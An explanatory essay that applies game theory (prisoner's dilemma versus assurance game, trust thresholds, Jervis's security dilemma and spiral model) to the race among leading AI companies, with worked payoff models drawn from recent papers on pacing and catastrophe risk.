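# Misperceiving an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma among AI firms

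## The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and how to tell them apart

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both, the parties would all gain from cooperating but may fail to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, they fail because each does best by exploiting the other's cooperation. In an assurance game, nobody wants to exploit anybody, but the parties may still fail to cooperate if they doubt that the others will do their part. Writers often describe the competition among the leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as a prisoner's dilemma. However, most of these companies may be in an assurance game and mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma.

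The competition needs explaining because many of the people who run it say they would like it to go more slowly. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. Pacing, as the firms use the word, means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced systems gain capabilities, without halting development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief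 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before he wrote this, and two days after he wrote it, the company announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this sequence of events.

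### Two games that differ in one ranking

Reduce the situation to two firms, A and B, with two choices each. A firm can show restraint, which here means holding the growth of its systems' capabilities to a pace that safety work can match, or it can race, which means advancing as fast as possible. That makes four outcomes, and each firm attaches a value, its payoff, to every one of them. Call a firm's payoff R when both show restraint, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it shows restraint alone. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff.)

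In a prisoner's dilemma each side ranks T first, then R, then P, then S. Here is one with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is A's dominant strategy because it is better in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both firms race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone.

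Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested this structure in early 1950 by persuading colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The game became the usual model of the nuclear arms race, though *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) was already challenging that use during the Cold War.

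To get an assurance game, swap the top two payoffs. Each side now likes R best, and it still prefers P to S.

| Assurance game | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A now does better by matching it (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 instead of 0). Neither firm has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. Both firms do better under mutual restraint, but the race is also stable because a firm that switched to restraint alone would drop from 2 to 0.

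The game's older name, the stag hunt, goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, which is worth less. In the strict version, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do, so T equals P. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2004) also applies the name to a variant in which hunting hares pays somewhat better when the other hunter goes after the stag, because there is then no competition for hares. The matrix above follows this variant, which seems more natural for firms, since they would presumably rather race alone than against each other.

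The word "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) compared an "isolation paradox" with an "assurance problem" while discussing how much a society ought to save. Both are games with many players. According to Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, they differ only in what a player gets when everyone else cooperates. In the isolation paradox, which is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, the player still does better by defecting. In the assurance problem, the player does better by cooperating, but only if all the others do. That condition is hard to meet in an industry with several leading firms, a difficulty that the two-firm matrix doesn't show.

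### What the reported facts leave open

In his Davos article, Hashim described the executives as "trapped in a prisoner's dilemma" by their own account, because each of them wants a slower pace but refuses to be the only one to adopt it. The first half of that reason means that a firm prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (R above P). The second half means that it would rather race along with the others than hold back alone (P above S). Both rankings hold in the first matrix and in the second. The description in Axios of a "classic prisoner's dilemma" has the same gap: AI may be safer if everyone slows down together (R above P), and a lab that slows down alone risks defeat (P above S), but nobody can tell from this which game the labs are in.

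Asking governments to step in does not show which game a firm is in either. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a rule that bound everyone, because it would get R instead of P. A firm in an assurance game would welcome the same rule, because the rule would remove doubt about whether the others will cooperate. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that each state would give up its own power to defect if the others were similarly restrained. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind indicated at Davos that he would back a pause if every company and country joined it. This too is a preference for R over P, because the question assumed that his own firm would pause.

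The games differ in how a firm ranks R against T. The question that tells them apart is whether a firm would hold back if it were certain that its rivals would hold back, and go on holding back, whatever it did itself. A firm that would do so has the preferences of an assurance game, while one that would use the opening to pull ahead has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals' restraint must be unconditional. Otherwise the firm may be holding back only because it expects them to retaliate, in which case it is comparing R with P again. Neither Transformer nor Axios reports an executive's answer to this question.

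People who feel they are in a race may never consider the outcome in which neither side races. Jervis reproduces part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers what would happen if only Britain built a line (T), if only Russia did (S), and if both did (P), and recommends building. It leaves out the case in which neither built (R). The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma rank T, S and P in the same order, so they can't be told apart without knowing where R ranks.

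Repetition complicates the test somewhat, because a firm that would gain from racing alone this year may still hold back so that its rivals keep holding back next year. Jervis noted that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt. R and T should therefore cover the whole competition, where T is the value to a firm of racing throughout while the others hold back throughout.

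### How much trust restraint requires

Knowing that it is in an assurance game does not yet tell a firm what to do, because its best choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will show restraint. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives it pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

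The left side is what A gains by holding back if B does too, weighted by the chance that B does. The right side is what A loses by holding back if B races, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The expression on the right is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a firm should also show restraint. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint should therefore race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

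In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the first inequality, not even certainty that the rival will hold back. This is the earlier comparison of R with T in algebraic form.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If being left behind is a catastrophe for the firm, say S = −10 with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 67 percent to 92. Similarly, in Jervis's hunting example, a hunter who will starve without food that day is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Raising the reward for racing alone to T = 3.9, with S at its original value, puts the threshold at 95 percent. Close to the boundary between the two games, a firm in an assurance game will therefore behave almost exactly like one in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint may be hard to achieve.

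### The true game and the believed game

A firm presumably knows its own ranking of the four outcomes but can be wrong about its rival's. That is an error in a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else wants or believes. The phrase "misperceiving an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma" is a little loose, because the firm need not think that it would itself exploit a restrained rival. It thinks that the rival would exploit it, and racing is the right reply to such a rival. Combining what the firms want with what they believe about each other gives four pairings.

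| | Each thinks the other ranks R above T | Each thinks the other ranks T above R |
|---|---|---|
| Both rank R above T (true assurance game) | Both may show restraint, but will race if they doubt each other's actions | Both race, each wrongly expecting the other to exploit restraint |
| Both rank T above R (true prisoner's dilemma) | Both race, each hoping to catch the other holding back | Both race, and neither is mistaken |

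A race can occur in every cell, so the fact that AI firms are racing does not by itself favour any of the four.

The misperception thesis puts them in the upper right. It consists of three claims: (1) most of the firms rank R above T, (2) they think it so likely that their rivals rank T above R that their trust falls below the threshold, and (3) they would show restraint if they judged those rivals' preferences correctly. If the first is false, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to change the payoffs or bind the players. If the second is false, they already judge each other's preferences correctly and are racing for some other reason. The third could be false even if the first two are true, because a firm that learned its rivals' true preferences might still not trust them to act on those preferences.

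The thesis does not need every firm to be mistaken. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a model with two kinds of player. Normal players have assurance-game preferences, while bad players, or hardliners, race whatever the other does. A normal player can show restraint only if the probability that it is facing a hardliner is below a cutoff. The cutoff is one minus the trust threshold, or one third with the numbers used here. Suppose that B is certain of A's good intentions, but A's suspicion of B is above the cutoff and B knows it. A races out of suspicion, and B races because it foresees this, though B has no false belief. One misjudged firm is therefore enough to produce a mutual race. Under Sen's condition that everybody must join in, one real hardliner is also enough, so the word "most" in the thesis carries some risk.

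### Doubt about preferences and doubt about actions

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the mutual race remains an equilibrium even when suspicion is below the cutoff. Two firms can each be nearly sure that the other would like mutual restraint and still race, because each expects the other to race. This doubt about a rival's actions is different from a false belief about its preferences.

Jervis explained why a hunter might fear that another will give up his own first choice. The other might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or might fear that a third member of the group is unreliable. A hunter can have these fears without being mistaken about what the other wants. The same reasons apply fairly directly to AI firms. A company that sincerely prefers mutual restraint could misjudge how dangerous its next system is, give in to the prospect of a large commercial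 gain, or speed up because it distrusts a third company. Its leaders could also be replaced by others with different preferences, a problem Jervis raised about governments, which cannot bind their successors. A rival may be justified in worrying about these possibilities.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception" for imperfect observation of its actions. The false belief in the misperception thesis concerns preferences, so in their terms it falls under mistrust, despite the thesis's name. The distinction matters more than the labels because the two problems have different remedies. Credible evidence of what a rival wants can correct a false belief about its preferences, while a firm unsure of its rival's actions needs a way to observe them.

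The two can also reinforce each other. Suppose, in a version of the model where B moves first, that A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is a hardliner, well below the one-third cutoff above which A should race. A always recognises racing but has a 10 percent chance of mistaking restraint for racing. B shows restraint, and A mistakes it for racing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, A should now put the chance that B is a hardliner at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent. A single mistaken observation has taken A far past the cutoff and left it badly wrong about what B wants, even though its reasoning was sound.

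## Whether the payoffs of AI firms fit an assurance game

The misperception thesis depends on the actual payoffs, because a firm can mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma only if it is in an assurance game. How a firm ranks mutual restraint (R) against racing alone (T) depends largely on the size of the prize, how much of it goes to the winner, how likely racing is to cause a disaster, and how much of the harm the racing firm itself bears. Economists and philosophers have built several models from these factors, but most describe states, and their conclusions do not apply unchanged to firms.

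### A model with numbers

Suppose that advanced AI offers two firms a prize of 100. If both show restraint, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 90 and its rival gets 10. If both race, they get 45 each, because a race wastes part of the prize. In a disaster, each firm loses its share and a further D. The probability of disaster is zero if neither firm races, p if one does and q if both do. (In the trust threshold, p meant the chance that a rival shows restraint.) Here are the average payoffs for three sets of numbers.

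| | D = 100, p = 10%, q = 15% | D = 100, p = 25%, q = 30% | D = 1,000, p = 5%, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| T = 90(1 − p) − pD | 81 − 10 = 71 | 67.5 − 25 = 42.5 | 85.5 − 50 = 35.5 |
| P = 45(1 − q) − qD | 38.25 − 15 = 23.25 | 31.5 − 30 = 1.5 | 40.5 − 100 = −59.5 |
| S = 10(1 − p) − pD | 9 − 10 = −1 | 7.5 − 25 = −17.5 | 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

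With a 10 percent risk, racing alone is worth 71 and mutual restraint is worth 50, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 25 percent, racing alone is worth only 42.5, so each firm would rather match its rival's restraint. It would still race against a racing rival, because racing is then worth 1.5 and restraint is worth −17.5. The trust threshold in this game is 19/26.5, which means restraint is the better choice only if a firm thinks its rival is more than about 72 percent likely to show restraint too.

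When a disaster costs 1,000, a firm should hold back even if its rival races. Joining the race would raise its expected share of the prize by 31, from 9.5 to 40.5, but its expected loss by 50, from 50 to 100. This result depends on the second racer making disaster more likely. If it didn't, a firm facing a racing rival would always do better to race too.

The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game lies where R equals T. Setting 50 equal to 90(1 − p) − pD and solving for p shows that a firm prefers mutual restraint when

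p > 40 / (90 + D).

If a firm would lose only its share of the prize (D = 0), racing alone must carry a risk of more than 44 percent. That threshold falls to 21 percent when D = 100 and to 3.7 percent when D = 1,000.

Changing the other quantities can also turn one game into the other. If the prize in the assurance game doubles while D stays at 100, racing alone brings 110 and mutual restraint brings 100, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone racer in the original prisoner's dilemma wins only 65 and its rival keeps 35, T falls to 48.5, which is just low enough to make it an assurance game.

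How much of the harm the firm bears matters at least as much. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 worth of damage for each firm's part in it, but each firm would bear only 100 of this. With risks of 5 and 10 percent, T is then 80.5 and P is 30.5, so firms that would have held back unconditionally if they bore all the damage are in a prisoner's dilemma. D is whatever the decision-maker counts as a loss, which may be the value of the company or may include the lives of everyone in it. The model treats a firm as one actor, although its investors, staff and founders may rank the outcomes differently.

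Two firms can also be in different games because they disagree about the risk. If A believes the figures of 25 and 30 percent while B believes 10 and 15, A would match B's restraint, but B would race whatever A did, so A would race too. A would be right to expect B to exploit its restraint. Telling each firm what the other wants would not help, but evidence about the danger might, if it persuaded B. Some apparent mistrust between AI companies could be disagreement about the risk.

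### The case for an assurance game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China face an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the paper, calls for a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put their survival first. The paper takes no position on whether these assumptions are true, but argues that anyone who accepts them should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

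A state that saw its rival nearing such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project finished. A system that could overwhelm a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires an abrupt jump in capability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would race only if it expected others to.

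They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text.) The trust threshold is then 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. This fits their claim that checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect.

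The low threshold depends on setting the payoff for restraint alone at 0, just below that for a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own premise that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. Another example in the same paper implies a high threshold. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure of China's restraint. The argument from shared danger gives good reason to think that R is above T, but much less reason to think that restraint requires little trust.

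*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed model, in which two states choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Every state loses C if control of the superintelligence is lost. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI experts, and zero if the winner paused. Each state's chance of winning depends on the states' relative capabilities and on the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

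If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little technological uncertainty, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a state would join a mutual pause once C exceeded about 1.6, and would pause even against a racing rival once C exceeded about 8.9. Below 1.6, the only outcome is a race, which the researchers call "Preemption". The game is an assurance game between the two thresholds, which they call the "Trust" world. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

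Extinction is plausibly more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, so an assurance game looks easy to reach under the model. But the thresholds differ for leaders and followers. If one state has a 73 percent chance of winning when both do the same, it would join a pause once C reaches about 0.4, while the state behind would join only once C reaches about 2.8. With C at 2, the leader would accept mutual restraint and the follower would exploit it, even though they agree about every risk. With a larger lead, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up over some range of C.

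Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether a government's estimate is above or below any threshold.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human cognition in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one country will develop it and receive A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's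 chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in what the researchers call a coordination game, with the structure of an assurance game, if c is larger. Say that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the dilemma disappears once the expected cost of the danger is above 16. Despite the title, then, the model doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It gives a condition, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate whether the condition holds.

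They set c to the same value whether one country accelerates or both do. As the worked example showed, racing is then always the best reply to racing, so restraint can never be a dominant strategy in their model. They also assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, and they leave differing perceptions to future work. Roussel and colleagues do the same with differing beliefs about C. Neither model can therefore represent players mistaking an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. The models can only help establish whether the actual game is an assurance game.

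*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before criticising it. On this view, AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Defenders can add that AGI would bring enormous benefits, that it would be better to have them early, and that alignment research needs advanced systems to work on, so going slowly would delay safety as well. The paper models this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma that gives each side 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone.

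They then change the payoffs one at a time. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race would increase several largely independent dangers, including nuclear instability and misuse by whoever controls the technology, and solving alignment would remove only one of them. A race would also leave less time to study systems at each level of capability. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to mutual restraint, because they question whether the winner would dominate. Dominance might take a lead of many capability levels, and rivals could catch up by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs, or they could sabotage the leader. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. The result is an assurance game with a trust threshold of one third.

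The first change, making a mutual race worse, does not by itself end the dilemma, because racing alone still has the highest payoff. After the second, a country would have to be certain of its rival's restraint before holding back made sense. Only the third produces an assurance game, and it relies partly on agreements and means of enforcement that the philosophers admit are still poorly developed. A country racing alone also risks disaster, but they subtract nothing from its payoff for this. Doing so could have produced an assurance game more directly, as that risk decided the game in the worked model.

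Anyone who models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to argue that the winner takes most of the prize and that racing alone is fairly safe for the racer. Both claims are easier to defend for firms than for states, where each is open to serious doubt.

### What changes when the players are firms

Some of the dangers that might restrain a state matter less to a company. A firm would suffer in a war between great powers, but it does not decide on war and would probably give the risk less weight than a government does. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power among the dangers, but it could attract the people who expected to hold that power. Losing is presumably less terrible for a firm than for a state, because the firm may go bankrupt but its staff do not come under a hostile power. That makes S less extreme and lowers the trust threshold, but it does not affect whether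 R is above T.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then working at OpenAI, gave an early account of the problem for developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because customers, courts and regulators ordinarily penalize companies for unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a system is. Much of the harm may fall on third parties or future generations, or may be too diffuse to trace to one company. The damages from a very large disaster could also exceed what any company can pay, which would give the company a financial reason to discount the excess. In the worked model, these conditions lower D and push firms towards a prisoner's dilemma.

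Askell and colleagues take a more mixed view of the benefits of being first. The first company can protect its discoveries, secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and win customers who then find it hard to switch. But a later entrant can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and likely regulations. Askell and colleagues accept that the advantage of being first may be weak, and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

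"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" leaves open whether AI firms face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A common definition of a collective action problem requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper requires only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so its definition also covers assurance games. It lists five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust, a higher payoff for mutual cooperation (R), a higher payoff for cooperating while the other defects (S), a lower payoff for defecting while the other cooperates (T) and a lower payoff for mutual defection (P). In a single round, only raising R or lowering T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

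In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined how far profit alone could motivate firms to avoid a catastrophe. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace below the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care about no other harm. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

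The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens, compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the extra rate of profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. Below it, each firm prefers a mutual race to mutual pacing (P > R), so the firms are in what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game whose individual rounds have this form. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe earn 59 each, and two who never do earn 68 each if no disaster occurs. Playing safe is better for both only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. If AI executives sincerely want a mutual slowdown, their firms are not in Deadlock.

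The upper cutoff corresponds to the extra profit growth from racing alone. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in an assurance game. But unless the hazard later rises past the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if each firm would quickly discover the other's race and respond. A firm that could hide its lead for long enough would race, so it ranks T above R and paces only because the other would retaliate. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long a firm can hide its progress, so R is at least as high as T.

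That upper cutoff is high. Suppose that racing alone would double a firm's profits each year relative to pacing, and that the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. In the model, the chance of disaster would then have to be about 50 percent a year before the firm preferred mutual restraint out of self-interest. The model assumes that profits can grow exponentially forever, which favours racing, so the figure is probably too high for real companies. Still, it suggests that firms interested only in profit will be in an assurance game only if the danger is extreme.

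The misperception thesis is more plausible for firms whose leaders count harms beyond lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any of the wider social losses into account. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case. They consider this assumption unrealistic because the people who run and staff companies care about the effects of their products. A chief executive who expected to die in a disaster along with everyone else could easily have a D of 1,000 or more, and would then prefer mutual restraint if the risk of disaster were a few percent. Payoff models can't show whether such concerns outweigh revenue when a company makes its decisions.

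A firm's position can also change as the technology advances. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms develop at a constant speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm whose rival has stopped at the same level should continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits from the next step exceeds the hazard. This repeats the comparison of T with R at every step. The firm continues whatever its rival does while the technology is fairly safe, but once the technology is dangerous enough, the firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

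Competition for customers postpones that moment. In one of the paper's examples, the market's value to a firm rises with the firm's own technology at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, the switch comes at time 1.0, when the hazard is 0.3. If a technical lead also wins market share, at the paper's moderate sensitivity of 1, the switch comes at time 3.5, when the hazard is 0.8. The misperception thesis could therefore be false of the AI companies at one stage of development and true at a later one, even if their leaders' values stay the same.

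Like Jervis, Askell and colleagues hold that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, so firms may show restraint even when the payoff for defecting alone (T) exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). Here too, a firm may wrongly believe that its rival would not reciprocate.

This route to cooperation depends on the competition lasting. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn interim returns until it does. When arrival in each round is unlikely, a threat to accelerate permanently after a single breach can sustain restraint, provided that joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration. When arrival is near, the final prize counts for more and fewer rounds remain in which to punish a breach. A firm's interim returns are mostly sales, and the firm with the better model may well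 gain customers from its rival immediately. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round. If so, the threat of retaliation would restrain firms least when their systems were advancing fastest.

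## How rivals misread each other: theory and evidence from the Cold War

Most payoff models of the AI race assume that the players know what their rivals want. Scholars of the Cold War could not assume this, so they asked how two governments that each mainly wanted safety could come to see each other as aggressors. The misperception thesis about AI firms is largely an application of their answers.

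### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe and provokes a response. John Herz identified the problem in 1950 and the historian Herbert Butterfield discussed it a year later, but *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) credits Jervis's 1978 article with explaining how the dilemma can lead states with compatible goals into competition and war.

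Jervis observed that people can protect themselves without endangering anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states often can't. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct. Germany did intend its fleet as a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to German colonies and trade.

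Leaders also disagree about how much danger they would face if a rival took the lead. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to be secure even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. In the simple games, this is a disagreement about S, the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects.

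Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Frontier AI development probably meets the second condition, because from outside, a large training run looks much the same whether a company wants the model for alignment research or for taking its rivals' customers.

Glaser points out that if a rival simply matches a state's new weapons, this explains why the state loses the advantage it had just gained, but not why it ends up less safe than before it armed. One possible explanation is that arming makes the state seem more aggressive to its rival.

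### How a spiral develops

Jervis's spiral model describes how two states that want only to keep what they have can come to see each other as aggressive. Suppose state A feels exposed and builds missiles. State B has no plans to attack A, so it sees no defensive reason for the missiles and suspects that A means to use them. B then builds missiles too. A knows that its own missiles are for defence and assumes that B knows this too. A therefore believes that a peaceful B would have had nothing to fear, and takes B's missiles as proof that B is aggressive. A builds more, and B sees this as confirming its suspicion.

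Leaders keep this going by failing to see that their own arms may frighten others and that others may be arming out of fear. Jervis's example is from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, saying that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, the Soviets would object only if they were planning aggression.

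Jervis's earlier book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which Glaser cites for the fuller account of the spiral, also draws on attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour. People tend to attribute their own actions to circumstances and other people's to character. A government will explain its own arming by the dangers around it, but its rival's arming by the kind of regime the rival is. AI executives seem at least as prone to this. Those who believe they are racing so that a careful developer will be in front know their own motive, but their rivals see only the models they release.

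Leaders who don't understand the security dilemma will think that money is the only cost of arms. When in doubt, they will buy more to be safe, and they will give little thought to conciliation because they believe that only strength brings security. Jervis concludes that two states with such leaders, both content with the status quo, will very probably end up in more conflict than their situation requires.

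These beliefs can change. According to Jervis, most American decision makers had accepted by the 1970s that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack. He thought this partly explained détente, the easing of tension in that decade. One survey found that 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or just expand.

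### Suspicion without bias

In the spiral model, rivals seem to misread each other because of bad psychology, which suggests that clearer thinking would prevent the problem. Jervis had written that states often can't infer a rival's motives from its weapons and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that if the weapons reveal nothing about motives, seeing them should not change a state's opinion of its rival.

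Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race between players who are uncertain about each other, and showed that a build-up can rationally increase fear even when nobody is biased. As Glaser summarises the result, a spiral can occur between two peaceful states, A and B, if B merely thinks A might know that B is harmless. A state that knew this would have no defensive reason to arm, so B treats A's arming as some evidence of aggression.

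A small calculation, simpler than Kydd's model, shows why. Say B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is a hardliner. A peaceful A would build up only if it was afraid of B, and k is B's estimate of the chance that a peaceful A is afraid. After a build-up, Bayes' rule puts the probability that A is a hardliner at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8k).

| B's estimate of the chance that a peaceful A is afraid (k) | Chance that A is a hardliner, after the build-up |
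|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

If B is certain that a peaceful A would be afraid, it learns nothing from the build-up. If B puts the chance at 40 percent, the build-up takes it past the one-third cutoff, above which it should arm too, given the payoffs of the original assurance game. B may be wrong about A, but it has reasoned correctly. The last row shows Acheson's position that no innocent nation could be afraid.

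Bias therefore makes the problem worse, because a government that can't see that others may fear it will set k too low, but the problem would exist even without bias. Similarly, the leaders of two AI companies could misjudge each other badly without either being foolish or paranoid, and urging them to be more charitable might not help much. They would need better evidence, the subject of Kydd's later work on reassurance.

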